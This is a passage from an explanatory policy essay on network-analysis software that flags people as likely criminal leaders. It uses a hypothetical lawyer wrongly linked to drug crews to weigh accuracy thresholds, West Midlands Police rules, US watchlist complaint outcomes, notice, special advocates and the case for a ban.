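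Dempsey wants additional evidence for indirect links. He also wants the software to show when it has guessed that two addresses or names match, and an investigator to review what each connection consists of. This would help with link errors like one he describes from fraud detection, where a system links people because they all work for the biggest employer in a small town.

The rule on indirect links would protect D's other clients, who are two steps from C, but not D, who speaks to C directly. Reviewing the connection would help D if the investigator asked why the calls took place. Such reviews take staff time, and Dempsey gives no figures on how many false links they remove.

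Another proposal is to report a rank as a range that shows how uncertain it is. Catlin and colleagues test how far a ranking changes when some contacts may be missing. In the seven-person network, if one link might be wrong, D's rank could be anywhere from first to joint last, which would make the label "likely leader" hard to justify. But D is a lawyer, and if the police then confirmed every link, the range would shrink to first place and the label would look more secure.

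The West Midlands rules call for analysts to use the Probability Yardstick, a British scale that attaches percentages to words. "Likely" means roughly 55 to 75 percent, and "highly unlikely" 10 to 20 percent. If there were 1,000 real couriers in the SKYNET example, a phone flagged by the better version would have about a 10 percent chance of belonging to one. An analyst using the scale would have to call that "highly unlikely", even though a high score gives quite a different impression. The scale takes almost no effort to use, but it requires an estimate of precision that agencies often lack.

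Tests on known cases could supply that estimate. West Midlands Police say that each network project comes with a technical report on its accuracy, and that intelligence staff have checked the results by traditional methods. Such checks can expose faulty software, but staff who already suspect D may agree with the software for that reason. A better test would include lawyers, relatives and others whom police had investigated and cleared, and count how many the software ranked as leaders. The Infinito data include only four known outsiders, too few for this test.

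Such tests also need people who will question the results. One member of the West Midlands committee said that managers in business often do not challenge the data science because they do not know how, and that data scientists do not challenge the managers' reasons for wanting it.

### From a lead to an action

Supporters and critics of these tools widely agree that a score should only be a lead. Under the West Midlands rules, police may not target anyone directly because of what the software shows, and users must check the original intelligence before acting. Papachristos and Sierra-Arévalo want police officers, social workers and residents to check the results, because they may know who a person is or why two groups are fighting. They also want agencies to decide what a list is for before making it. If the purpose is to offer help to people at risk of being shot, listing D by mistake might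 lead to nothing worse than an unnecessary visit.

Corroboration works only if it comes from evidence the tool did not use. A detective who looked D up in the public register of lawyers, then found D's name in the court files for C and E, would within an hour have a good innocent explanation that another month of phone records would not provide. Listening to the calls might settle the question, but conversations between lawyers and clients are normally confidential, so the police may be unable to use the best evidence of D's innocence.

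No study described here has measured how often detectives find the innocent explanation in a case like D's. The closest evidence comes from the European passenger data, where reviewers rejected most of the automated matches.

How much corroboration police need should depend on what they plan to do. Let *b* be the benefit of acting on a correct label and *h* the harm of acting on a wrong one. Acting is worthwhile on average only if the probability that the label is right exceeds *h* ÷ (*h* + *b*).

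| Action | Harm if wrong, compared with benefit if right | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a file | One-twentieth | 5% |
| A month of surveillance | Equal | 50% |
| Arrest | Nine times | 90% |

On these assumptions, a SKYNET flag with 10 percent precision would justify reading a file but not surveillance. The Infinito model's 81 percent would justify surveillance but not an arrest. People will disagree about the ratios, partly because the people harmed are rarely those who benefit.

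*Terrorist Watchlist* (2025), an audit by the Government Accountability Office for Congress, explains that the American watchlist already has several levels of consequence. To put someone on the No Fly List, officials must reasonably suspect them of involvement in terrorism and conclude that they pose a particular kind of threat, such as an attack on an aircraft. Other suspects face extra searches. Officials must therefore establish something more serious to stop a person from flying, but the basic standard is still reasonable suspicion.

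The lowest level consists of "exceptions", people who do not meet the standard of reasonable suspicion but are connected to known or suspected terrorists. American citizens in this group can lose access to faster airport screening, and permanent residents can face closer immigration checks. If C and E were suspected terrorists rather than drug dealers, D might be listed as an exception even if nobody suspected D of anything.

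### Correcting a label that has already spread

A correction has to reach everyone who received the incorrect information. Part 23 requires agencies to record who received information, when and why, and to tell recipients about corrections. In Maher Arar's case, Canadian police did not withdraw the labels they had sent.

West Midlands Police also tell users to report errors to the data team and to alert partner agencies as soon as possible. The force planned to share its decisions with outside bodies such as housing teams, but not the charts behind them. Regional police units, however, could submit a list of names and learn whether each person was in a West Midlands criminal network and how high they scored for the harm linked to them. For D, the answer would be yes, and the regional unit would not learn from it that D was the crews' lawyer.

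The ethics committee asked for a clearer way to remove errors, including those that had already reached other agencies. It also wanted the force to have a way to reconstruct what an officer had seen on a given day. In June 2021 the dashboard could not easily do that, although the force was working on it. The force planned to update the networks every week, so if prosecutors charged D a year later, the chart that first made D a suspect might no longer exist in the same form.

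Disclosing the chart to the defence could expose the mistake about D, since a defendant who saw it could explain the calls. But sample guidance in the West Midlands rules tells officers to treat such material as sensitive and not to disclose it before consulting the intelligence department. This secrecy may protect informants. A committee member asked whether a network might expose one of the force's own informants, who would naturally have links to the people they inform on, but officials thought this unlikely because they remove identifying details from intelligence and restrict access to it. A judge can decide what the defence may see, but only if the prosecution discloses that the chart exists.

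Expiry dates are among the few safeguards with a visible effect. In California, far more gang records are removed because they expire than because someone requests it. Expiry removes correct labels as well as incorrect ones, so police may lose useful history. It would also do little to help D while C and E remained clients, because each new call could look like fresh evidence.

Retention rules in the West Midlands were looser than the American five-year limit. Police could delete records of the least serious offences after six years without a further offence, but kept some public protection records until the person's hundredth birthday. When a committee member suggested removing people who had stayed out of trouble, an official pointed to these rules.

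Outside review has its own limits. Too few members attended the June 2021 meeting to make its recommendations final. The committee publishes its papers and minutes, so outsiders can see what the police proposed and what worried the members. *Ethical review to support responsible artificial intelligence (AI)* examined the committee's influence using 26 interviews and other methods. Such a study can show whether advice changed a project, but measuring how often labels are wrong would require checking individual files, as the CalGang auditors did.

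### What happens when people complain

American travellers who think they are on the watchlist, or that officials have confused them with someone who is, can complain to a Department of Homeland Security programme called DHS TRIP. US citizens, nationals and permanent residents made about 20,000 complaints between December 7, 2021 and September 30, 2023. GAO found that only 289 concerned the watchlist. Many of the others came from people whom officials had searched for unrelated reasons, such as random selection.

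| Outcome of the 289 complaints | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No change to the person's status | 171 | 59% |
| Removed from the watchlist | 88 | 31% |
| Mistaken for someone on the watchlist | 21 | 7% |
| Moved to a less restrictive level | 9 | 3% |

The 21 cases of mistaken identity are clear errors, and the government can fix them fairly simply by putting the traveller on a "cleared list" or telling border officers to ignore the false match in future.

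Excluding those 21, 268 people were on the list, and officials removed 88 of them, about a third. Just Security reports the same proportion from the 2025 watchlist report of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog with access to classified files. This does not mean that a third of everyone on the list is there by mistake, because people who complain may be more likely than others to have a good case, and some removals reflect a change in circumstances, such as the end of a relationship with a suspect. Some of the 171 people whose status did not change may also have been listed wrongly, since most of them could not see the evidence they needed to answer.

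During the period, only nine people got as far as asking for more information about why they were on the No Fly List. Eight of those cases were still open when the period ended, and officials moved the ninth person to a less restrictive level. One person appealed to the head of the Transportation Security Administration, who kept them on the list.

This record supports the case for better procedures. Complaints led officials to remove or downgrade 97 people, so review can change outcomes even when the evidence is secret. GAO made 24 recommendations, including an annual review of some listings and time limits for handling complaints. The agencies that commented agreed with every recommendation addressed to them, but by August 2025 they had fully carried out only one.

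Just Security also recommends that watchlist records include "mitigating information", facts that suggest a person is not a threat. The privacy board's report contains almost no detail about such information because agencies objected on law enforcement grounds. If D's record noted that D represents both men in court, every later reader would see that fact next to the suspicion, and someone could correct the label without D having to discover it first.

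The board is now much weaker. By April 2026 it had only one member, according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026). A critic quoted there said the board no longer had the multiple members or the independence it was supposed to have. A single member can still read classified files and write an accurate report, but there is no colleague to publish a dissent.

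### Would notice warn the real suspects?

Telling D about the label would probably get it corrected quickly if D is a lawyer, but could ruin the investigation if D is a boss. The US government therefore usually refuses to confirm or deny that someone is on the watchlist. According to GAO, the government fears that people would change their behaviour, avoid detection or destroy evidence, and that disclosure would reveal how investigators found them. The FBI also instructs local police who stop a listed driver not to reveal the listing. A real leader could also use repeated complaints to find out which phones or associates the police had missed.

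This argument for secrecy is persuasive during an active investigation, but much weaker once the investigation has ended or when the person already knows that officials suspect them because they could not board a plane. Neither the police nor their critics seem to have published figures on how often giving notice has damaged a case.

Delayed notice is one compromise, and American law already uses it for wiretaps. A judge must normally notify the people named in a wiretap order within 90 days after it ends, but can postpone this for good reason. A similar rule for leader labels would let police watch D in secret for a limited time. They would then have to tell D or persuade a judge that they still needed secrecy. The rule would not prevent the first few months of wrongful surveillance, and agencies would have to spend time on notices and extensions.

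Another safeguard, mainly for cases that reach a hearing, is a security-cleared advocate. Britain introduced "special advocates" in 1997 for immigration appeals involving secret evidence. They can read the evidence and challenge it on the person's behalf, but after reading it they generally need permission to discuss the case with that person. This protects informants, but the advocate may be unable to ask the person to explain the evidence.

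In D's case, an advocate might see that D had called C and E on the same evenings but not know that both men had court hearings the next morning. D could explain the calls immediately. In *Secretary of State for the Home Department v AF* (2009), which concerned restrictions on terrorism suspects, the House of Lords held that the suspect must know enough about the allegations to give the advocate effective instructions. Telling D "we suspect you of passing orders between two crews" might meet this requirement without revealing which calls the police had recorded.

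Security-cleared advocates are expensive, and they cannot help someone who never gets a hearing. So they are better suited to cases of travel bans, deportation and detention than to the much larger number of leads that police use to choose whom to watch.

### The case for a ban

Some campaigners think better procedures would only make a bad practice look respectable. Amnesty International's British branch called for a ban on predictive policing in 2025. Applied to leader labels, the argument would be that contacts do not show who gives orders, so checking them more carefully cannot make the label reliable. Relatives, neighbours and lawyers will keep appearing in these networks because they have good reasons to know the people in them. The burden will also fall most heavily on places where police already record the most encounters.

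Campaigners can also point to the poor record of existing safeguards. Auditors found unsupported entries in CalGang even though it had written rules. Few people challenge a label they cannot see, and a watchdog can lose most of its members. A ban would be easier to enforce than a long procedure, since an inspector would only need to check whether the database contained a field for "leader" or "gang member". Police in Portland, Oregon, stopped officially designating people as gang members in 2017, so a force can work without such a list.

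Police would object to a ban on labelling people as leaders, arguing that they have to identify leaders because arresting only drug couriers leaves the organisation intact. Officers might also keep using the label in private notes and conversations, where no auditor could find it. A ban on all network analysis would end uses that do not require calling anyone a leader, such as finding people at high risk of being shot.

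A narrower ban would meet several of these objections. Police could keep mapping contacts and following leads, but could not record someone as a leader or member because of contacts alone. They would need evidence of something the person had said or done, such as giving an order or sharing out money. In a related point, Dempsey questions whether a network connection alone justifies investigating someone or intervening against them.

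Under that rule, the analyst could record that D had called C and E but not label D a "likely leader". The police would lose very little, since they could still look into the calls. The rule would also make D less likely to be wrongly listed on a watchlist or in a gang database, though a detective who saw the chart could still follow D for a month.
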